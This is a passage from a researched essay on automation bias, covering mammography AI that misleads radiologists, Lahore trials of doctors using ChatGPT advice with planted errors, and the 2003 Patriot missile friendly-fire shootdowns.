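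Wrong marks on normal mammograms had the opposite effect. On the 14 that the software had flagged, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, meaning that readers raised fewer false alarms. This is probably because the marks carried scores, and a low score may reassure a reader who was already worried. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers had found suspicious unaided. When the software marked three places on it, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, only two readers still wanted to recall the woman.

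Both results would also follow if the readers had become less willing to recall anyone in the second round. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found such a shift in a larger study, described below. The shift would still be an effect of the software, but a more general one than following a particular wrong prompt.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the software had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second, down from 0.47 without AI. Taib told Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, that this suggests they searched less hard. But a 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detected cancers. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it, much as some of the Berlin students opened the right reading without taking it in. The readers were also new to the software, and the study covered only one product.

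### When both readers see the same prompt

Double reading is useful because the second reader may catch what the first missed. This happens less often when the readers' mistakes are not independent, meaning that one reader's miss makes the other's more likely.

The figures from Taib and colleagues allow a rough calculation. A reader who finds 71% of cancers misses 29%, so two independent readers would both miss the same cancer about 8% of the time (0.29 × 0.29). If both use software that fails to mark the cancer, each misses 61%, and both miss it about 37% of the time (0.61 × 0.61). The second reader still helps, but the pair misses more than four times as many of these cancers as it would without the software. This can happen even if the readers never talk or see each other's notes, because both see the same misleading image.

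The calculation assumes that readers are independent when they work without software, which is too optimistic because some tumours are faint and anybody may miss them. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), second readers could see the marks of the first reader, which was sometimes AI and sometimes a radiologist. Of 368 readings of a breast with cancer, the first reader missed 52. If the second readers had missed cancers independently at the same rate, both readers would have missed about seven, but both missed 32. Difficult tumours must account for part of the gap, and seeing that the first reader had marked nothing may account for the rest, but the study cannot separate the two.

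Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested double reading followed by a consensus discussion on mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. The team assessed the mammograms first without AI and then with everyone seeing the same AI output. With AI, the team missed 39 cancers it had found before and found 16 it had missed, so sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. The software alone had a sensitivity of 69%. Neither the second reader nor the discussion prevented the loss, probably because all the participants had seen the same scores.

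But the AI also improved specificity from 67% to 86%. Of the 379 healthy women, the team would have recalled 124 without it and 53 with it. Readers who see cancer in every second image become quick to suspect it, whereas the software had been set up for ordinary screening, in which cancer is rare. The AI therefore corrected a habit that the experiment had created, and a hospital might reasonably accept the trade-off in ordinary screening. The result shows that a shared tool moves both readers towards its own balance of misses and false alarms, whether or not that balance is good.

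The two readings are easiest to keep independent when the radiologist can't see the AI's decision, as in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial. In that trial, one radiologist plus the software detected slightly more cancers than two radiologists did (a ratio of 1.04, with a margin of error from 1.00 to 1.09), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The software and the radiologists also tend to miss different tumours. Sossavi and colleagues cite research showing that AI is more likely to overlook very small lesions without calcium deposits, while people more often miss larger lesions that have these deposits.

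Separate readings have drawbacks too. In the trial, they increased the number of cases needing a consensus discussion by 38%, and the radiologists in these discussions gave less weight to a suspicion raised by the software than to one raised by a colleague. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Such algorithm aversion can cancel the benefit of an independent machine reader, as deference can with a second human reader.

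### Better screening with software that misleads

AI has generally improved screening in large programmes, although these experiments make it look dangerous. The strongest evidence is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or screening with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet, reports the trial's final results.

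Conti (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, explains how the trial used AI for both triage and prompts. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Each radiologist looked at the images first without the software's marks and then with them.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
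|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. Before the trial, the researchers decided that the AI procedure would count as no worse if its rate of interval cancers was at most 20% higher than that of double reading. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure passed. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

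The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, so finding them early is a gain, but others might never have caused harm. Conti raises this concern about an earlier analysis of the trial, in which radiologists using AI found 60 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, against 38 without it. However, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is consistent with earlier detection helping.

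Software that badly misleads readers when it is wrong can still improve screening, mainly because it is usually right. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. This saves time when the software marks the right areas, but radiologists can miss cancers it leaves unmarked.

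Suppose 100 screened women have cancer and a single reader would find 71 of them unaided. The software marks 86 and misses 14, a rate that Sossavi and colleagues cite from another study. Among those 14, a reader using the software finds 39% instead of 71%, or between four and five fewer cancers. To make up for that loss, the reader has to find about 66 of the 86 marked cancers instead of 61. That is a rise from 71% to 76%, a modest improvement to expect from software that marks the tumour's location.

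Two readers who share the software need a larger improvement than one reader does. Working independently without it, they would both miss about eight of the 100 cancers. With it, they would both miss about five of the 14 unmarked cancers, so to do as well as before they could both miss only about three of the 86 marked ones. Each reader would need to find about 81% of the marked cancers, rather than 76%. The software adds less because the second reader was already catching many of the cancers it now helps the first one find, and its own misses do more harm.

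The trial avoided part of this problem by giving most mammograms one reader and saving the second for the riskiest. But if the software gives a cancer a low score, the woman loses the second radiologist who might have caught it. The results suggest that such cases were rare enough for other gains to outweigh them. However, the trial compared two complete screening procedures and did not measure how radiologists behaved when the software was wrong, so it does not contradict the experiments on wrong prompts. Gommers said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the results do not support replacing radiologists, because at least one still has to read every mammogram.

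### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

Many radiologists think the natural protection against automation bias is to read the mammogram before looking at the AI's output. Pesapane, a breast radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, puts this first among nine skills trainees should learn and calls it the cheapest protection available.

Evidence from the older software supports the same conclusion. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) cite studies in which poor software did serious damage when its marks were visible from the start. They conclude that the risk of misuse is lower when readers see the marks only on a second look.

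Pesapane's own experiment gives the idea much less support. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six radiologists read 200 mammograms in three rounds, at least a month apart: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the software. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the AI's grades by one step. The radiologists saw the advice before deciding in some cases and only after recording a first opinion in others.

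| Wrong advice followed | Advice only | Advice with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist saw the advice first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Radiologist read the image first | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Reading the images unaided first made a difference of only four decisions in 180. Radiologists who had already reached the right answer still gave it up for a wrong one about a third of the time. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found something similar among trainee radiologists. When they changed only their confidence after an unaided first read, they usually said it was because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

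The heatmaps look more promising because they halved the errors, but the study's design leaves two doubts. The radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last round, after seeing the same images twice. The researchers had also changed the grade while leaving the software's analysis of the image intact, so a heatmap may have pointed to evidence against the false grade. When real software makes a mistake, its heatmap is likely to reflect the same mistake. Pesapane warns elsewhere that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the software's assessment but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested heatmaps drawn by a senior radiologist and found that they did little to reduce the influence of wrong advice.

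An unaided first read probably works better when the rules limit what the AI can change afterwards. Eisemann and colleagues studied a German system with a "safety net", comparing radiologists' results with and without it across 461,818 women. The radiologist reads the mammogram first. An alert appears only if the radiologist calls it normal and the software considers it highly suspicious. The alert marks the suspicious area and prompts a second look, so the software can add a suspicion but cannot remove one. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of the women in those accepted cases had cancer. Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women when using it. They chose when to use it, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one, although the researchers adjusted for this.

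The protection was incomplete because the same system also labelled mammograms it classified as clearly normal, and radiologists saw that label before reading. They spent an average of 39 seconds on labelled mammograms and 67 seconds on the others. They still overruled the label at times, and found 20 cancers by doing so.

A one-way rule also has a drawback, which the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues helps to estimate. After seeing the AI's output, their two readers withdrew a suspicion 168 times and added one only six times. A rule against withdrawing would have kept the 57 withdrawn suspicions that were correct, but also 111 false alarms. Unless the consensus discussion removed it, each false alarm would have meant an anxious wait and further tests for a healthy woman. Screening programmes can weigh these outcomes against each other because they know roughly how much harm a missed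 cancer and a false alarm cause.

The best time to show AI output is still unknown. Gommers told AuntMinnie, in *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, that the same group is now comparing marks that appear at once with marks that appear only on request. Even if timing makes little difference to accuracy, a department can record each radiologist's opinion before the AI output appears. Comparing that opinion with the final decision and the eventual diagnosis would show how often the software leads radiologists to abandon correct readings.

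### Training radiologists against wrong prompts

There has been little research on whether training helps. The closest test is the second half of a study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues. Across the study's two experiments, 92 radiologists read the same 15 mammograms. In the second, some first watched a video about the limits and pitfalls of medical AI, some watched one about its strengths, some saw both sides, and the rest saw none. The AI's advice was wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. Radiologists in every group tended to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong, and the videos had only a limited effect.

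That result resembles the failure of warnings with professional pilots, but it is not strong evidence that training cannot work. The two experiments split 92 radiologists into seven groups, and about 13 per group is too few to detect a modest benefit. The video gave general information about AI but no practice at spotting its errors.

An experiment on lung scans had a similar outcome. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* compared introductory tutorials for an AI tool and found no significant difference in how radiologists then assessed the scans. But the radiologists changed their findings after seeing the AI's output in only 27 of 140 assessments, which left little room for a tutorial to make a difference.

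Sossavi and colleagues gave all their second readers a half-hour session with ten practice cases and a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common failures. Because everybody received this training, its effect is unknown. The researchers also tested a simpler measure, telling second readers whether the first reader was a person or AI. Second readers corrected a mistake by the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew this, compared with 13.6% when they did not. Most of the benefit with AI came from overturning false alarms. As in the Illinois experiments, people had something to question when a mistake was visible, but not when a mark was missing.

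Nobody seems to have tried the Berlin method on mammography readers, which would mean letting faulty prompts lead them to miss cancers in practice cases, showing them their misses, and testing them weeks later. Any hospital with follow-up records can assemble such cases from cancers that its software failed to mark. Dratsch and colleagues did the reverse, starting their experiment with ten correct suggestions that gave the radiologists reason to trust the software.

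Experienced readers may also need retraining when the software changes. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser warns that doctors used to a reliable system may not notice when an update to the AI or the X-ray machine makes the AI perform worse. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images from its own population. These tests would show trainers which errors to teach, and hospitals would not have to rely on busy radiologists to notice the decline.

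Second readers could catch the software's mistakes because they had the original mammogram to examine, and they did so best when they formed their opinion without seeing the software's marks.

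## AI-trained doctors using ChatGPT: the Lahore trials

Mammography software adds marks and a score to an image, while a language model gives the doctor a written argument, with likely diagnoses, the findings that support each one and the tests to order next. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist, and Ayesha Ali, an economist, both at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), have run trials of how doctors handle such arguments, including when some are wrong. Every doctor in these trials had already trained in using AI. In the first two trials the course lasted 20 hours, ten times the instruction that students at the US Command and General Staff College received before their AI war game.

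### The course and the cases

The abstract of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the group's summer 2025 trial with 44 doctors registered in Pakistan. Their course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial's registration (*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva) also required hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation. According to LUMS, the 20 hours of training for the group's previous trial included how to recognise the AI's mistakes. It is unclear whether the doctors practised on cases in which the model misled them, as the Berlin trainees did, or were mainly taught that it could mislead them.

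Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with access to the usual medical references and an optional ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to spot them. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

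AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) describes a scoring plan that gave points for reasoning as well as for the answer. For each case, the doctor listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps. A plausible diagnosis earned one point. Each set of findings earned up to two, as did the choice of most likely diagnosis. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to.

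Doctors could therefore earn 12 points for evidence for and against the diagnoses, but at most two for the top diagnosis. In the American trial described below, which used a very similar scheme, markers did not penalise sound reasoning about a wrong diagnosis. If the Lahore markers did the same, a doctor could accept a wrong diagnosis, argue for it competently and score fairly well. The total score would then understate how often the advice misled doctors.

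### What the wrong advice cost

| Average per case | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice differed between the groups in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap comes entirely from the altered cases and is twice as large there, at 23 to 28 points on the reasoning score. On the same assumption, doctors who received flawed advice named the right diagnosis in 54% to 62% of the altered cases, compared with about 90% for the other group. The loss was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice, since almost a third of participants did not consult ChatGPT.

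It is harder to say how much of the gap was due to automation bias. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk announcement from the Saudi university KAUST, describes the comparison group as "unassisted", but those doctors had ChatGPT's correct advice. The gap therefore includes the loss of useful help as well as any harm from the flawed advice. A doctor who would have missed the diagnosis without AI has not committed a commission error in the full sense, because the wrong advice did not replace a better judgement.

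The first effect could be large. In the group's previous trial, access to GPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points, about as much as the flawed advice seems to have lowered them on the altered cases. The comparison is rough, because the two trials had different doctors and may have had different cases. But it means the 2025 trial alone can't show that doctors given wrong advice did worse than they would have with no advice.

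Experiments with an unaided group suggest that wrong AI advice is worse than none. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive correct AI explanations, plausible but misleading ones, or none. Misleading explanations lowered accuracy below that of students with no explanation, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, add that misled students tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. These students had not yet begun clinical work, so experienced doctors might resist misleading advice better. However, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced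 clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Whether the course helped

Both groups in the 2025 trial had taken the 20-hour course. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after this training, but not whether the training reduced the effect. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or 25. Testing this would require four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each split between sound and flawed advice.

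The group's previous trial does not fill the gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 58 doctors completed it between December 2024 and May 2025. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The abstract concludes that AI education is critical to effective collaboration between doctors and AI, but every doctor in this trial was trained too, and the groups differed only in whether they could use the model.

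The argument for training relies on comparing the Lahore doctors with those in an American trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 25 doctors GPT-4 and another 25 only conventional resources. None had to take a course first. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that training in prompting might help, and the Lahore doctors, who had such training, gained far more than the American doctors did.

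But the American doctors scored 74% without AI and the Lahore doctors 42.6%, so the Lahore doctors had much more to gain from any competent adviser. The Lahore doctors also used a newer model. Either difference could account for much of the contrast, and neither trial measured how well doctors resisted wrong advice. A course that teaches doctors to get more from a model might even increase their reliance on it, including when it is wrong.

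One experiment does randomise training. In *Effects of interacting with a large language model*, Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues (2024) planned to have 158 medical students in Berlin diagnose two emergency cases with help from either ChatGPT or a human coach. Half would first read instructions on three causes of diagnostic error (limited knowledge, settling on an answer too early, and overconfidence), with examples of questions to ask the adviser. The instructions disappeared once the student moved to the next page. Their preliminary results, in *ChatGPT vs. Human?*, compare the two advisers but not the trained and untrained students. Students prepared less before consulting ChatGPT than before consulting the coach. They also asked ChatGPT more questions that built up a diagnosis and fewer that tested one, the kind that would expose a wrong answer.

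No published trial appears to compare how often trained and untrained clinicians follow a language model's wrong advice. The Lahore trials put an upper limit on how much such a course can help, but its benefit is unknown.

### A traffic light for each answer

The group's next trial changed what doctors saw as they made decisions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes 72 AI-trained doctors who each evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the advice given to every doctor contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the doctors saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to give them realistic expectations, and a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light.

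The trial's registration, under the same title on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, required at least ten hours of earlier training with a language model and explains how the rating works. Three language models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each state how confident they are in the recommendation. The software averages the three figures and picks a colour:

- Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests.
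- Orange means that it is above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green means that all three models are 100% confident, and a standard safety warning still appears.

Suppose ChatGPT gets 80% of the test questions right. Confidence ratings of 60, 70 and 80 average 70, so the light is red. Ratings of 90, 95 and 100 average 95, so it is orange. The boundary between red and orange is a rule of thumb, because it compares the raters' confidence in one answer with ChatGPT's overall accuracy.

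Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the gain could be trivial or nearly as large as the loss in the 2025 trial. The abstract gives a single figure for all six cases. The cues may have helped only on the three flawed cases, where the gain would then be about 15 points, or they may also have made doctors more willing to accept sound advice. The difference matters for calibrated reliance, but the overall figure cannot distinguish between these possibilities or show which of the two cues produced the gain.

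Unlike the "Verify" prompt that failed in the Illinois experiments, the traffic light can show doctors which recommendations deserve more of their time. It also takes little effort to use, since doctors don't have to remember anything from a course.

The test of the warning light was probably easier than real use would be. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's advice themselves, and the raters may find a model's own mistakes harder to spot, especially since one of the raters is the model that gave the advice. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so the light had far more errors to catch than it would in a clinic. Doctors who trust the light also shift some of their reliance from one machine to another, so the obvious follow-up is to show them green lights on wrong answers.

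### Diagnosing before seeing the advice

The radiologists who read an image unaided before seeing wrong advice still followed the advice about a third of the time. Trials of the same precaution with language models have had mixed results.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), built a version of GPT-4 that analyses a case and lists where its analysis and the doctor's agree and disagree. They randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see the AI's analysis first or to write down their own first. Doctors who went first then pasted their answers into the system, read its response, and revised or kept their answers.

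| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' own answers, before any AI | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |

The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for the patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. After the doctors who went first read the AI's analysis, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. They had not taken a course. Everett and colleagues say a facilitator demonstrated the system and reminded them that it could make errors. A well-designed system may therefore produce some of the benefit that the Lahore group credits to training.

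Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI scored about 90% on its own. With an AI that accurate, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their scores. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgement were more likely to defer to it, particularly when it came with an explanation. Both findings fit the idea that seeing the advice first increases deference, which helps or hurts depending on whether the advice is right. A hospital or military headquarters would have to know how often its model errs, and how badly, before deciding on accuracy alone whether staff should see its advice first.

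The order also affected the AI's answers. Everett and colleagues had instructed the system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. The doctors' answers had evidently influenced its analysis despite the instruction. A staff officer who writes an assessment first would likewise have to keep it out of the prompt until the model has answered.

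Committing to an answer can also make people too stubborn. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) had 186 medical students choose between two diagnoses, then showed them a ChatGPT explanation of why the other was correct. Some students also saw the warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it. They gave the advice about half the weight that people gave to advisers in similar earlier experiments. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could not lower their trust further. The researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so the experiment cannot show whether students were right to keep their first answers.

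Evidence attached to the advice can overcome that resistance, whether the advice is right or wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares the answers that 46 physicians gave unaided and with a language model. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. Over 736 answers, that works out at roughly 110 mistakes corrected and 20 to 25 introduced. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. Physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

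Here the citations seem to have discouraged checking, although they are supposed to help people check. Physicians judged which citations supported the advice, so the figures may partly reflect how convincing they already found it. Even so, an officer who sees a doctrine manual cited beneath a paragraph is in a similar position, and the citation helps only if the officer opens the manual and finds that it supports the claim.

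### How close this is to staff work

These trials resemble staff work more closely than the cockpit or mammography experiments do. The advice is open text with reasons, not an alarm or a mark on an image, so a wrong answer can look as carefully argued as a right one. Doctors could also choose whether to consult it, as officers using GenAI.mil usually can. Fluent writing may make automation bias worse, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. Researchers could test it by giving doctors the same wrong diagnosis once as a bare label and once with a page of reasoning.

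Military planning is closer to choosing a treatment than to making a diagnosis, because it involves weighing risks without a single correct answer. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial of treatment decisions with 92 practising physicians. According to *AI Consilium*, the physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. The markers used criteria that experts had developed in advance, and a military staff has no such criteria when it compares courses of action.

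*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in 16 Kenyan facilities, where 103 clinical officers (clinicians who are not physicians) treated 9,691 patients with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. The assistance appeared safe, but any benefit was probably modest. Large gains on written cases with known answers may therefore be a poor guide to results in practice, and the same caution applies to military officers who do well in a classroom exercise.

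Written cases also leave out false information about the patient. In the Lahore cases the errors were in ChatGPT's advice, which a doctor could check against the patient's details. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an experiment in which Omar and colleagues put one false detail, such as an invented laboratory value, into each of 300 cases. Six language models accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 66% of their answers on average, and in 44% when the prompt was designed to prevent it. Newer models may do better. For a staff officer, the equivalent is a mistaken report from a unit or a false one that the enemy has planted. Comparing the model's summary with the report would not expose the error, because the summary would match the report.

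Staff officers may, however, have information that the model lacks. In the earlier Lahore trial, GPT-4o alone outscored the doctors who used it by 11.5 points on average, but the doctors did better in 31% of cases. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. An officer who has driven the route or knows the battalion commander has such context, and a course could teach officers to ask themselves what relevant information they have not given the model.

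The Lahore doctors could have caught the planted errors because each case contained evidence that contradicted them, and the doctors had the medical knowledge to recognise it.

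## Patriot missile crews after the 2003 shootdowns

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air-defence crew had about a minute to decide whether a symbol on its radar display was an incoming missile. The crew fired and killed two British airmen. Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed an American pilot. The doctors in Lahore, by contrast, had more than ten minutes for each written case, and no patient came to harm when they followed bad advice. Several official reviews followed the shootdowns, and the Army spent years revising how it trained the crews.

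### What Patriot automates and what its crew decides

Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar follows each detected object as a separate "track". Its software classifies each track by speed, flight path and response to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. Each battery has its own radar, launchers and control station, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

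In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot software identifies and ranks targets but cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Engineers adapted Safeguard's logic for Patriot, which works in lower and far more crowded airspace. His main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, so operators have few chances to influence the system once it is on.

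When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came home confident in the system. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to a 2024 study of automation bias by Kahn and colleagues.

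### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. As the aircraft began its descent, Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The display showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no answer and fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

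The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The crew had little with which to test the classification:

- The IFF query added almost nothing, because the software had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a missile. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
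- All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. If the power failure had silenced the whole transponder, this code would not have helped either.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the aircraft as friendly.

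The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, but that includes the missile's flight. The board judged that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore have been the best check available, but the crew could have been killed if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile.

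### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so some units put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries told a command centre they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion level then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order had the effect of a command to fire. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile at the expected location, but it did find a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died near Karbala.

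Accounts differ on whether the command centre meant to fire. US Central Command's investigators wrote that its staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests a deliberate decision based on a false report. Hawley describes something closer to mode confusion, as when the Asiana crew relied on an inactive autothrottle. Trainers would address a false report by teaching crews to doubt a track, and a misunderstood order by teaching mode awareness. If Hawley is right, the safeguard added after the Tornado shootdown helped to cause the F/A-18 shootdown, because it turned an order that sounded like preparation into a decision to fire.

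The second battery's report may have looked like confirmation, but if the same interference affected both radars, the report was no more independent than the opinion of a second radiologist who has seen the same software marks. The crews also had very little time. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask the Air Force for permission to fire.

### What the reviews blamed

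The RAF board found that the Army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered generic threats rather than Iraq's particular weapons, and did not focus on spotting false alarms. Hawley reports in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the Army's own board of inquiry similarly criticised "rote battle drills" that left little room for critical thinking, and a "blind faith in technology" among Patriot's developers and users.

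According to Hawley, drills came to dominate because units needed certified crews to fill the duty rota. Instructors therefore concentrated on getting soldiers through the procedures, and a correctly performed drill became the measure of readiness. After 1991 the Army had also reduced the training and experience level of its crews.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then the head of air defence artillery, asked Hawley's laboratory why crews had lacked vigilance in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team blamed developers for automating every function they could and leaving operators to monitor the result. The team also found that crews had trusted the system uncritically, but it was reluctant to blame them for doing what their training and commanders had encouraged. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished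 1992 paper, so he was not a neutral observer, but the RAF board, which had no such history, also criticised the training.

The reviews also disagreed about individual blame. Central Command found no negligence by the Tornado crew, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, the Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it concluded that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this conclusion hindsight bias.

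The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, put less emphasis on the crews. The first shortfall it listed was the encrypted IFF system, which had also performed poorly in many training exercises. The second was the weak links between air-defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software.

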